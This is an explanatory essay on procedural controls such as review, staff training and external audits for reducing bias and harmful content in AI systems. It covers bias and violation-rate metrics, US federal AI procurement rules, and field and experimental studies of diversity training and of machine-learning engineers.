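# Procedural controls for reducing bias and harmful content in AI systems

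## What procedural controls are and how they could change a model

Procedural controls are rules about how an organisation's staff must work, such as who approves a change to an AI system, what people have to learn before they do a job, and which outsiders get to test the result. An organisation can use these rules to reduce bias and harmful content. It can also change the system directly, by retraining the model or filtering its outputs. A system is biased when it treats people unfairly, for example by advancing fewer women than men with similar records when it ranks job applicants. Harmful content is output that breaks a stated content policy, such as hate speech, sexual content involving minors or encouragement of self-harm.

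A procedural control can change a model only indirectly, through the decisions of the people who build, adjust and buy the system, and increasingly through those of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited supervision. An organisation can easily show that it has a procedure, because following one produces attendance lists, signed approvals and audit certificates. To show that the procedure changed the system's outputs, it has to measure them.

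### Review, staff training and external audit

In a review, a second party checks work before it takes effect. For example, an engineer might want to add a line to a customer-service chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user message. Under a release review, the engineer can't release the line to users until a colleague has read it, run a few hundred test prompts with and without it, and approved the difference in the chatbot's responses.

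Staff training is meant to improve people's judgement before they produce work to review. Many AI companies rely on raters, who label data or score model outputs using written guidelines. If raters keep marking reclaimed slurs as hate speech, even when members of the targeted group use them in friendly talk with each other, the company might give the raters a two-hour course with worked examples.

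An external audit is an evaluation by a party outside the organisation that built or uses the system. New York City, for instance, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, treats independence as the main issue because conflicts of interest can compromise the information an audit yields, and prefers to call a product team's examination of its own product an "evaluation" or "assurance". An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and record outputs, which is enough for many bias tests. Access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, helps an auditor test whether a customer could remove the model's safeguards by training it further. Outsiders can audit a system before its launch only if they know about it and either the company invites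 them or the law gives them the right.

AI agents can now take part in these procedures. An agent can draft a new line for the system prompt, review a colleague's draft or run an auditor's test prompts. Staff training applies less directly to agents, because the equivalent of a course is either adding written rules to the agent's instructions or further training its weights. Both are technical changes to the agent, but they are still procedural controls for the product the agent works on.

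### From a procedure to an output

For any of these controls to change model behaviour, meaning what a system outputs or decides, three things have to happen in order. The procedure changes a decision by a person or an agent. That decision changes something that shapes the system. The altered system then behaves differently. Six things do most of the shaping:

| What shapes the system | How it affects behaviour | A decision that a procedure could change |
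|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns patterns from the examples | Which records to include and how to label them |
| Rater guidelines | Raters apply them when they score or label | How to word the rule on reclaimed slurs |
| Reward signal | Training pushes the model towards outputs with a higher score, often one derived from raters' judgements | How much weight to put on safety against helpfulness |
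| System prompt | The model receives it with every conversation | Whether to approve a new line |
| Output filter | A separate program blocks outputs that it classes as violations | Where to set the blocking threshold |
| Release decision | It settles which version users meet | Whether to ship, delay or withdraw |

Government buyers of AI have arrived at much the same list. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025), director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), suggested what federal agencies might ask of vendors, including training activities that affect factual accuracy, system-level prompts, content filters, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs.

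Formal procedures can easily fail to govern the actual work, which organisational researchers call decoupling. Raters may pass the quiz at the end of the course on reclaimed slurs and go on labelling as before. Reviewers may approve changes unread when the queue is long, and an audit may produce a document that nobody with authority acts on. As Diakopoulos puts it, audits produce information that others still have to understand and apply.

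Suppose the course works, and the raters now label one item in five differently. If they produce 10,000 labels a month and the company trains its filter on a million, a month of better labelling changes 0.2 per cent of the training set. The company may also not retrain the filter until next year. In other cases, the person who makes the better decision cannot change the system directly. An employer who learns from an audit that a rented hiring tool disadvantages women can complain or stop using it, but cannot retrain it. Federal agencies are in a similar position when they buy through resellers. Vought acknowledges that the scope for direct changes to the product then depends on how willing the original developer is to cooperate.

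The last link, the technical change itself, can also fail. A model told to ignore applicants' sex can still infer it from first names, women's colleges and career gaps. A stricter filter may block more hate speech but also much harmless writing about hate speech. An update to the underlying model can quickly undo improvements that came from a careful review.

Evidence about one link is therefore weak evidence about the whole chain. A finding that trained raters label more consistently shows a change in human decisions, but not whether the model's outputs changed. It is just as easy to wrongly credit a control for a change in outputs. If a chatbot's violations fall in the month after an audit, the audit may be responsible, or the developer may have released a new model that month for other reasons.

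### Measuring bias

The oldest measures come from employment law. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that a tool recommends or advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer's intent. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) words the threshold as "less than four-fifths", so the tool in the example narrowly passes. If 39 women advanced, the ratio would be 0.78 and the tool would fail.

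The ratio is easy to compute, but it ignores the number of applicants. If a tool advances 50 of 100 applicants of one sex and 40 of 100 of the other, the ratio is 0.8. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 15 times in 100 even if the tool favoured neither sex. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same two rates, the ratio is still 0.8, but chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 tries. The ratio also hides differences when most applicants get through. A tool that advances 98 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women has a ratio of 0.82 and clears the threshold, although it rejects women at ten times the rate of men.

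The legal status of the four-fifths rule is changing. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. *Title VII and AI* (2023), from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, addressed adverse impact in AI hiring tools. On 8 December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Liability for unequal outcomes remains under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. According to the EEOC's summary of the plan, which the National Law Review quoted before the vote, other agencies may continue to apply the guidelines. The arithmetic is still useful, and researchers and auditors can report impact ratios without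 treating 0.8 as a legal threshold.

In a paired test, the tester submits the same input twice, changing only a protected attribute such as gender, and compares the outputs. For example, the tester might submit a CV once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Because many models give different answers to the same input, the tester repeats this over many CVs and several runs, then reports the average difference in score or the share of pairs in which the decision changes.

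The two methods can give different results for the same tool. A tool that rejects everyone with a career gap longer than a year and advances everyone else passes the paired test, because changing the name doesn't change the outcome. But if 10 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women have such gaps, the tool selects 90 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women, an impact ratio of 0.67. A tool can also mark down women's names and still select men and women at equal rates, if the women who apply have stronger records. A study that reports only one of these measures can therefore miss bias that the other would detect.

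### Measuring harmful content

The basic measure of harmful content is the violation rate, the share of outputs that break the policy. Testers can compute it on a fixed set of prompts to compare results on the same inputs before and after a procedure. However, developers come to know the set and may tune the model to it. The set also over-represents whatever its makers thought to include.

The alternative is to sample real user conversations from live traffic. This captures actual exposure, but the rate depends on what people happen to ask, so it can fall just because a group of hostile users left. Serious violations are also rare enough for a sample to miss. If a company checks 3,000 conversations and finds none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, or 10,000 violations a day for a service with ten million daily conversations.

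A person or program must also decide what counts as a violation. Suppose a classifier catches every real violation but wrongly flags one in 100 harmless outputs, on a service where one output in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 outputs, it would flag about 1,100, of which 100 are real violations. A procedure that halved the real violations would reduce the number of flagged outputs to about 1,050, a change an analyst could easily miss.

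A credible claim that a procedure reduced harmful content needs both the violation rate and the rate of wrongful refusals, which is the share of acceptable requests that the system declines. A chatbot that refuses every request has no violations but is useless. Tightening a filter can likewise lower the violation rate by making the system refuse more requests, including acceptable ones.

### Rival meanings of "bias"

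All of these measures depend on a view of what a fair system would do, and people disagree about that. For *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, on the abstracts of 6,520 papers. They found 18 topics and two broad conceptions of bias. The technical conception concerns how well an algorithm performs, and the sociotechnical one concerns its social and ethical consequences. Some researchers use "bias" to mean a statistical setting that an engineer can turn up or down, without implying any wrongdoing.

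People who agree that bias means unfairness to a group can still define it in conflicting ways. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified, and a tool identifies them without error. Its error rates are equal, at zero, but it selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, an impact ratio of 0.8. To equalise the selection rates at 50 per cent, the tool would have to advance ten unqualified women, a false-positive rate of 10 in 60 for women against none for men. To equalise them at 40 per cent, it would have to reject ten of the 50 qualified men. Either change would require a different standard for each sex, which violates the principle that identical cases should be treated identically. The calculation assumes we know who is qualified, but someone who favours equal selection rates can reply that this is itself a judgement, often based on past ratings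 by managers who had biases of their own.

American officials have the same disagreement about the law. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including the 1978 guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department objected that employers could face liability for unequal outcomes "without regard to the employer's likely intent", and that this pressured them to discriminate by race. On that view, an employer who adjusts a tool until its impact ratio passes 0.8 may be introducing bias.

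### The federal rules on "unbiased AI"

A further meaning, political even-handedness, entered US procurement in July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order applies to large language models (AI that generates text) that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty ("truth-seeking"). They must also be nonpartisan, and their developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements ("ideological neutrality"). The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. Tuning a model to portray women as engineers half the time might therefore reduce bias under a sociotechnical definition but increase it under the order's.

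The rules are almost entirely procedural. Under Vought's memorandum of December 2025, agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and every new contract for a language model must contain terms on the two principles. Vendors provide at least a usage policy, a summary document about the model, resources for users and a channel for complaints. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the results of bias evaluations, and the memorandum's example is a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for a speech in favour of each party's tax plan and compare length, tone and refusals. Choosing pairs that really mirror each other is hard. If the evidence favours one side of a factual dispute, a truthful model will answer the two prompts differently, and a tester who looks only for symmetry will record that difference as bias.

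Vought set no pass mark for such tests, and vendors can supply the results themselves. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for allowing this self-evaluation and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The rules give agencies documents about what shapes a model, but may not lead anyone to change it. The main reason to expect changes is that agencies can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct an identified breach.

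The memorandum is in force until December 2027, unless OMB extends it. Agencies have carried it out in different ways. The Department of Energy issued instructions to its contracting officers in May, in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued template contract language on 20 October, which its branches can adapt.

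The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, has moved away from the original wording in its own contract clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), GSA mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgements after commenters objected. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model respond factually, and must report within seven days any material change that materially increases biased output. The government may also run its own automated tests for bias and unsolicited ideological content, and may suspend the model at any time. If officials use these powers, the clause will bear more directly on model behaviour than any document request does. The clause is an interim policy, and the law firm Wiley expects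 formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Studies of procedural controls in different settings test different steps between a procedure and a model's output. Field studies follow courses and review panels in organisations, sometimes for years and with people's careers at stake, and can show whether a procedure changes what staff decide. Most of these studies don't involve AI, so any effect on a model's output is an inference. Experiments on engineers, raters and people who supervise AI involve work closer to the model. Random assignment lets experimenters attribute a difference to the training or checklist, but the tasks are usually short and participants know that little depends on them.

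Tests on models and agents measure behaviour directly. A researcher can run the same thousand prompts with and without a written rule, or with and without a second agent as reviewer, and count the differences. But the prompts may not resemble real use, and a result from last year's model may not hold for this year's.

Before-and-after studies of audits examine commercial products in use, so they are useful for testing whether outside scrutiny changes outputs. They need a comparison, such as similar products that were not audited, because vendors constantly update their systems for other reasons. Records of compulsory audits cover many more organisations and show which ones complied and what ratios they reported. But these records rarely show what the same tools would have done without the law, and a firm that expects a bad ratio may find a way not to publish it.

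Incident reports and staff accounts can trace a failure through a company by showing who saw the change, who approved it, and which test nobody ran. They are the best source on how controls fail in practice. They cannot give a failure rate, because a review that stops a bad release seldom produces a report, and because both companies and departing employees have reasons to slant their accounts.

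## Field studies of training and review among human staff

Companies that build AI borrowed review and staff training from ordinary workplaces, where employers have run anti-bias courses, diversity committees and pay reviews for decades. Researchers who study these procedures measure attitudes, behaviour and outcomes. Attitudes are what people say they believe or intend, usually in a questionnaire. Behaviour is what they do at work, such as which applicants a manager shortlists. Outcomes are the results for the people affected, such as who holds management jobs or how large a bonus each employee gets.

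Much of this research concerns diversity training, a loose term for courses meant to reduce prejudice and discrimination or help people work with colleagues unlike themselves. Companies spend about $8 billion a year on it, by one estimate.

### Attitudes change more easily than behaviour

In early 2017 a large global organisation invited 10,983 employees to take a one-hour online course on inclusive leadership, and 3,016 began it. In *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (2019), Chang, Milkman and colleagues randomly assigned those who began it to a course on stereotyping or a similarly styled control course on active listening. The stereotyping course presented research on bias, gave participants feedback on their associations between gender and careers, and had them practise responses to workplace scenarios.

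At the end of the one-hour course, trained employees scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than the control group on support for women and on intentions to behave inclusively. They scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on willingness to admit that they were as biased as other people. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The course had just made the desirable answers fairly obvious, so some of the difference may come from employees wanting to give those answers.

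The researchers measured behaviour through three real workplace schemes with no visible link to the course. Three weeks after enrolment closed, the employer invited staff to name up to five colleagues to mentor over coffee. Trained employees named an average of 0.003 more women than the control group, effectively no difference. Three weeks later, they nominated no more women for an excellence award than the control group did. At 14 weeks, employees were asked to give a new recruit a short phone call, and the course had no significant effect on whether they favoured a woman or a man.

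Some groups did change their behaviour. The course led women in the United States to name about one extra woman for mentoring for every five of them trained, mainly because they used the scheme to approach senior colleagues of either sex. US employees also nominated slightly more colleagues from racial minorities for the award, but minority employees accounted for the increase. In general, attitudes changed most among people with the least supportive views, but behaviour changed mainly among people who were already supportive, so the course would have done little to change how an employer's least sympathetic managers treat women.

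Few studies of diversity training measure more than trainees' answers to questionnaires. *Diversity Training Goals, Limitations, and Promise* (Devine and Ash, 2022) reviewed 250 articles published since 2000. Only 32 of them quantitatively tested a course for employees. Of those 32, 12 assigned people at random, and nine used a main measure other than trainees' own reports. Reliance on self-reports was even more common in studies of courses for doctors, nurses, teachers and other service providers, where 84 of 98 relied mainly on trainees' ratings of themselves. Very few checked whether patients or clients got better care.

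Zirn and Wisshak (2025), in *The impact of diversity training on workplace behavior*, pooled only studies that measured behaviour on the job at least a week after the course. Their search returned 4,853 articles, from which they included 12 studies. Training appears to have a small benefit, with an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.47). However, the average was 0.40 in the nine studies that relied entirely on trainees' own reports and −0.04 in the two that used company records or colleagues' ratings.

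Chang and colleagues' experiment is one of those two, and the other is Sanchez and Medkik's study of county government managers. According to Devine and Ash, colleagues rated the trained managers as less friendly towards non-white employees, apparently because the managers believed that complaints about them had led to the compulsory course. Two studies can't settle how well training works, but the difference suggests that people overstate how much a course has changed them.

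*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) provides the longest record of outcomes. It combines the annual workforce reports that 708 private US workplaces filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of when each workplace had adopted any of seven diversity programmes. Its model compares each workplace before and after adoption, adjusting for factors such as its size, lawsuits against it and the local labour force. The outcome is the odds that a manager belonged to a given group, which is the group's share of management jobs divided by everyone else's share.

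After a workplace introduced diversity training for managers, the odds for Black women fell by 7 per cent, while the odds for white women and Black men did not change significantly. Nearly all of these courses were live, and 70 per cent of the workplaces that trained managers made attendance compulsory.

### Training just before the decision

One explanation for these weak results is that the typical course takes place too long before any decision. A manager who attends in January may not shortlist anyone until June, and may have forgotten most of the course by then. General advice about stereotypes also doesn't tell the manager what to do differently when reviewing applications.

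Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, tested a course designed around this problem at a telecommunications and engineering company with about 100,000 employees. They randomly assigned the company's managers to three groups. Managers in the training group received an email linking to a seven-minute video when they had applications ready to review. In the video, two senior executives asked managers to judge applicants on skills, think about which perspectives their team lacked, and try to bring in someone from an underrepresented background. A second group received a similar video about building effective teams that did not mention diversity. The control group received nothing. Watching was voluntary, so the researchers counted every manager assigned to a video, whether or not they watched it, to avoid comparing keen managers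 with reluctant ones.

The main analysis covered 10,433 vacancies and 3,385 managers. The diversity video raised the likelihood that a woman was shortlisted by 3.0 percentage points, a relative increase of 12 per cent, but did not significantly raise the likelihood that a woman was hired. For applicants from outside the country of the vacancy, shortlisting rose by 2.7 points and hiring by 2.1 points, a relative increase of 20 per cent in hiring. This hiring result needs replication. The researchers had planned to study race and ethnicity, but used nationality because it was the only such data the company could supply. They also had to exclude the 39 per cent of vacancies where the nationality of the person hired was unknown.

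Companies may report such results more favourably than researchers do. Ericsson's *What does it take to increase the diversity of our hires?* describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports a 13 per cent increase in women hired. In the published analysis, the increase for women is not statistically significant.

The evidence that timing made the difference is weaker than the study's design suggests. Managers who hired several times received the email only once. If the video worked mainly as a reminder, its effect should have faded by the later vacancies, but Arslan and colleagues found no sign of that. They concede that timing may matter less than they had assumed. Managers may have learned something from interviewing a wider range of people, or may have concluded that senior management was now watching whom they hired. The video about effective teams came from the same executives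 at the same time and had no significant effect. This suggests that the explicit request for diversity mattered, although most of the differences between the two videos' effects were too small to rule out chance.

The request also makes it harder to tell whether the result reflects less bias. Managers may have given more weight to diversity, or simply done what a senior executive asked. Either would achieve the company's aim of putting more women on shortlists without showing that managers had become more even-handed, which a paired test could show.

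### The best case for training

Defenders of training can fairly reply that the critics have mostly tested one-off courses with no follow-up. *Expanding Workplace Inclusion of Employees Who Are Parents of Children with Disabilities* cites a meta-analysis of 260 samples in which the most effective programmes taught skills as well as awareness, ran over several sessions and mixed teaching methods. *Competence development among healthcare professionals through an online diversity training* reviewed 23 studies of online courses. All but three found benefits, and some of these were stronger in longer courses.

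In the most encouraging trial, researchers randomly assigned whole science and engineering departments at the University of Wisconsin–Madison to a workshop that treated gender bias as a habit people can break. Staff in the trained departments later reported that they fitted in better and that colleagues valued their research more. Devine, who helped run the evaluation, and Ash report that two years later those departments had increased their hiring of women compared with the control departments. Training whole departments may have helped because colleagues could remind each other of what they had learned.

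Having trainees plan what they will do after a course may also help. In Zirn and Wisshak's meta-analysis, courses in which trainees set goals or wrote action plans had an average effect of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for other courses. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers measured behaviour, because all seven studies of courses with planning used trainees' own reports, and the only two studies that didn't use them were of courses without planning.

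The argument for combining training with other measures has better support. Kalev and colleagues found that training worked differently at federal contractors, which have to write plans for hiring women and minorities and usually put someone in charge of them. At these contractors, the odds of a manager being a white woman rose by about 11 per cent after training began, and the odds for Black men rose by about 9 per cent. At other workplaces, the odds fell by about 9 per cent for white women and 11 per cent for Black women after training began. *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* (2020) likewise recommends building training into a wider system rather than offering it alone. This evidence suggests that training can help where an employer is already acting on the problem, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a course can start the change by itself.

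### Putting someone in charge

Three of the seven programmes in Kalev and colleagues' study gave a person or group responsibility for progress. They were full-time diversity staff, committees drawn from several departments, and affirmative action plans, which set yearly goals for employing women and minorities. The table shows how the odds of a manager belonging to each demographic group changed, averaged over the years a programme was in place.

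| Programme | Workplaces with it in 2002 | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 19% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | 11% | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |
| Networking | 19% | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
| Scoring managers on diversity | 19% | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
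| Diversity training | 39% | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |

Changes in odds look bigger than the corresponding changes in the share of managers. In workplaces that set up a committee, white women's share of managers rose from 23 per cent to an estimated 26 per cent, and Black women's from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent.

A committee can help because its members look at the figures regularly and can take a problem to someone who will act on it. In Snibbe's *Diversity Training Doesn't Work*, Kalev gives the example of a firm where women are missing out on the best cases. A committee could alert senior managers, help them set goals for sharing out the cases and make sure the women had the resources to do well. It would also notice if the diversity training wasn't helping.

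Making managers answerable seems to do less on its own. In laboratory experiments cited by Kalev and colleagues, people who expected someone to review their decisions showed less bias when assigning jobs. But workplaces that scored managers on diversity in performance evaluations had mixed results. One possible reason is that an evaluation covers many past decisions at once, so nobody uses it to correct any one of them.

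The main weakness of this study is that employers chose their own programmes. A new chief executive who cares about diversity might set up a committee and also promote more women, and the committee would then get credit for the promotions. Comparing each workplace with its own past accounts for stable differences between employers, but not for a change in management's attitudes that coincides with the new programme. Kalev and colleagues looked for signs of change two and three years before adoption, and repeated the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted each programme. The results held up, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

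### Reviewing pay decisions

The review process in Castilla's study of a large private company is closer to one that an AI company might set up, because the reviewers could change individual decisions. *Accounting for the Gap* (Castilla, 2015) analysed the performance-based rewards of almost 9,000 employees. Women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States were receiving less than US-born white men with the same performance score, in the same job and unit, under the same manager.

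Castilla showed management the gap and recommended changes. Senior managers then had to follow a set process and briefly justify each employee's award, and a committee gained the power to change it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Achieving Meritocracy in the Workplace* (2016). The company also gave top management figures on pay by gender, race and nationality, according to Government Executive's *The False Promise of Meritocracy* (2015). When Castilla analysed the awards again, the gaps had become negligible.

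This is a change in actual pay, but there was no comparison company. The managers also knew that a researcher had found them paying people unequally for equal scores, so they might have been more careful for a while under any new procedure. The company introduced justification, committee review and internal reporting together, so the study cannot show which of them was necessary. Comparing people with equal scores would also miss any bias in the scores themselves, such as a manager underrating women and then paying them according to those ratings.

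Transparency can also have side effects. *What happens to pay allocation when wages becomes transparent?* reports on close to 100,000 US academics over two decades. Making individual salaries public made pay more equitable and more equal, but also weakened its link to performance. This may be because managers who expect questions about a salary choose one that is easy to defend. Reviewers of AI systems could be similarly tempted, for instance, to approve a filter that blocks too much because nobody will blame them for it.

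### Structured decisions and formal rules

Employers can also leave less to the decision-maker's judgement. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores each answer against a written scale. Personnel psychologists have long found that such interviews predict job performance better than unstructured interviews. The format also removes some opportunities for bias, such as asking friendlier questions of applicants who resemble the interviewer, but it cannot help if the questions or the scale favour one group.

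Formal rules in general have a less impressive record. Kalev and colleagues counted each workplace's formal personnel policies, such as written hiring guidelines, job descriptions, promotion ladders and pay grades. Each additional policy was associated with a fall of about 1.5 per cent in the odds of a manager being a Black woman or a Black man, and with no clear change for white women. One explanation they offer is that formal systems add educational requirements that the job doesn't need. The result suggests that written rules are not necessarily fair, but it is only limited evidence about structured interviews, which were not included in the count.

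*Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* recommends practices that take people's identity into account over formal evaluations that ignore it. The objection to adjusting a hiring tool until its impact ratio passes 0.8 also applies to this recommendation.

Some changes in procedure avoid that objection because they apply to everyone and remove the step that causes the gap. Quartz describes a company that gave bonuses to whoever asked for them, and women asked far less often than men. When the company paid every earned bonus automatically, the gap disappeared. At Google, junior female engineers won promotion more slowly because they nominated themselves less often. That gap disappeared after a senior leader shared this finding and encouraged all engineers to nominate themselves when ready. These are company anecdotes without comparison groups, but in both cases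 someone first found the step where the gap arose, which a general course on bias would probably not have done.

### From workplaces to software

Across these studies, procedures change outcomes most when someone with the figures reviews particular decisions and has the authority to change them. General courses mainly change what people say. However, the evidence on courses is stronger because it includes randomised experiments, while the larger effects of committees and pay reviews come from employers that chose to adopt them.

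These effects would probably be weaker in AI work. The managers in these studies made the relevant decisions themselves. When a pay committee raises an award, the employee gets the money, whereas a committee that reviews a chatbot depends on engineers to find a technical fix. The committee may also lack data. Castilla's company knew each employee's gender, race, birthplace and performance score, but a chatbot's developer often knows none of these things about its users.

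Some of the effect on managers was probably also social. They knew colleagues and superiors would look at their choices, and they had reputations to protect. An AI agent that drafts a system prompt may not respond to review the same way, even if the reviewer catches the same mistakes.

Other differences favour software. A trained manager has to apply the lesson to every shortlist and can slip back into old habits, whereas an improved line in a system prompt stays there until someone changes it. If training or review improves one engineer's judgement on an important decision, millions of users could benefit, although one careless approval could do as much harm. Software is also much easier to test. Before release, a developer can run the same application through a hiring tool a thousand times under different names, which would be impossible with a manager.

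None of these studies measured harmful content. The tasks also differ, since deciding whether a post breaks a written hate speech policy is not much like choosing a colleague. A rater makes hundreds of similar decisions and can quickly learn which ones a supervisor would mark as wrong, so a course might work better on raters than it did on managers. Experiments on AI engineers and raters test such work more directly. For an engineer who builds a hiring tool, the closest equivalent to the video shown before shortlisting would be a prompt to check for bias while choosing the training data, when the choice is still easy to change.

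## Experiments on the people who build, label for and supervise AI

Researchers have run experiments on the engineers who build AI models, the raters who produce many of the labels the models learn from, and the supervisors who check a model's recommendations before anyone acts on them. When an experiment trains engineers, the researchers can test the software those engineers later write. Experiments on supervisors usually keep the AI's recommendations fixed and measure only what the supervisors decide.

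### Engineers with biased training data

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested whether better data, a reminder about bias or technical advice would lead engineers to write less biased software. About 400 machine-learning engineers each built a program to predict people's maths scores from details like those on a job application. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 people who were not in its training data. Most of the engineers were on a university machine-learning bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers hired online.

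The scores came from the OECD's survey of adult skills, which gives a standardised test to a representative sample of adults. The researchers could therefore compare each prediction with the person's test score rather than a manager's opinion. They also ran a paired test for gender on each program.

They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

| Training data | Added help | Result |
|---|---|---|
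| Biased | None (control group) | Baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Biased | A reminder that the data might be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly because of less random error |
| Biased | The reminder and a short paper on correcting biased data | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper, but most did not follow it |

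In the trial's registration, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" that fits stereotypes about who is good at maths. If women who are good at maths are missing from the data, a model learns a larger gap between men and women than exists. Employers' records can have a similar flaw, because employers see how well people perform only after hiring them.

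The data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of representative data came from its effect on the engineers' effort. Engineers who had representative data spent more hours on the task and responded more to incentives, which the researchers varied by changing the pass mark and the extra credit. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that an extra hour of work is worth more when the data are good.

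A reminder can improve accuracy without reducing bias much. Suppose a woman's real score is 260, and the programs in one group predict 250 on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the standard deviation squared, or 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful and the standard deviation falls to 15 points, the average squared error falls to 10² + 15² = 325. The predictions are much more accurate, but they still underrate her by 10 points on average. An employer that checked only accuracy might think the reminder had dealt with the bias.

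The technical paper explained, without jargon, how to correct for an unrepresentative sample. One standard method is to give more weight to underrepresented people. If the data contain half as many high-scoring women as they should, the engineer can count each of them twice. Engineers who understood the advice reduced bias, but they may also have been more able, since the experiment could not randomly assign understanding. Most engineers didn't understand the advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. Perhaps they lost time on an unfamiliar method or applied it wrongly.

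Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, engineers from minorities or engineers with low scores on an implicit association test wrote less biased programs. The test measures how quickly people pair words or pictures, here about gender and careers, as a sign of unconscious associations. The finding is weak for some minorities, because only about 5 per cent of the engineers, roughly 20 people across the four groups, were Black or Latino. Still, it gives companies some reason to doubt that hiring engineers who seem less biased is enough to produce a fair model.

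Averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's program cancelled out more error than averaging those of two men's programs, which were more likely to make similar errors about the same people. Averaging improves accuracy, but it can't remove an error that both programs learned from the same data, such as a tendency to underrate women.

This experiment measured the software as well as the people who wrote it, so it is unusually good evidence about whether a procedure changes a model's outputs. Its main limitation is that the engineers had a stronger incentive to correct bias than many do at work. The researchers scored every program on a representative population, so an engineer who corrected for the missing women could expect a better score. A company that tests hiring models on its own past records may instead give better scores to models that reproduce whatever bias is in those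 records.

The engineers also did this work in 2019, on a fairly simple prediction task. Coding agents can now do much of a statistical correction, so engineers who accept the advice may be less likely to fail at applying it, although someone still has to notice that the data need correcting.

### Ethics codes and arguments about bias

A more general approach is to give engineers a set of professional principles. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer and to respond to 11 short cases. In each case, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

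The researchers told about half the participants that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version, with a link to the full text. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards. The code had no statistically significant effect on either the students' or the professionals' answers to any case. That remained true when the researchers counted only students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page describing the company.

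In one case, a developer could either copy data to a personal drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. About 84 per cent of professionals chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code. Most people already knew the right answer, so the code could do little to improve their choices.

Other cases divided opinion more, but the groups were too small to detect a modest effect. In a case about collecting user data, 59 per cent of professionals with the code and 46 per cent of those without it chose the same option. With about 50 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap that size. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested whether the code adds anything to a general statement like that.

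Knowing about a real scandal may have had more influence. One case resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen cars ran software that cut their emissions only during official tests. Of the 63 students, 19 mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of those 19 said they would write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that teaching the case would change anyone's mind. An experiment with random assignment could easily test that.

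McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do and did not examine any software. The cases they took from developers' online forums were about topics such as intellectual property and code quality, not biased models. Their result is a reason not to count publishing a code of ethics as a safeguard, but it provides little evidence about more specific rules, such as one that requires a paired test before release.

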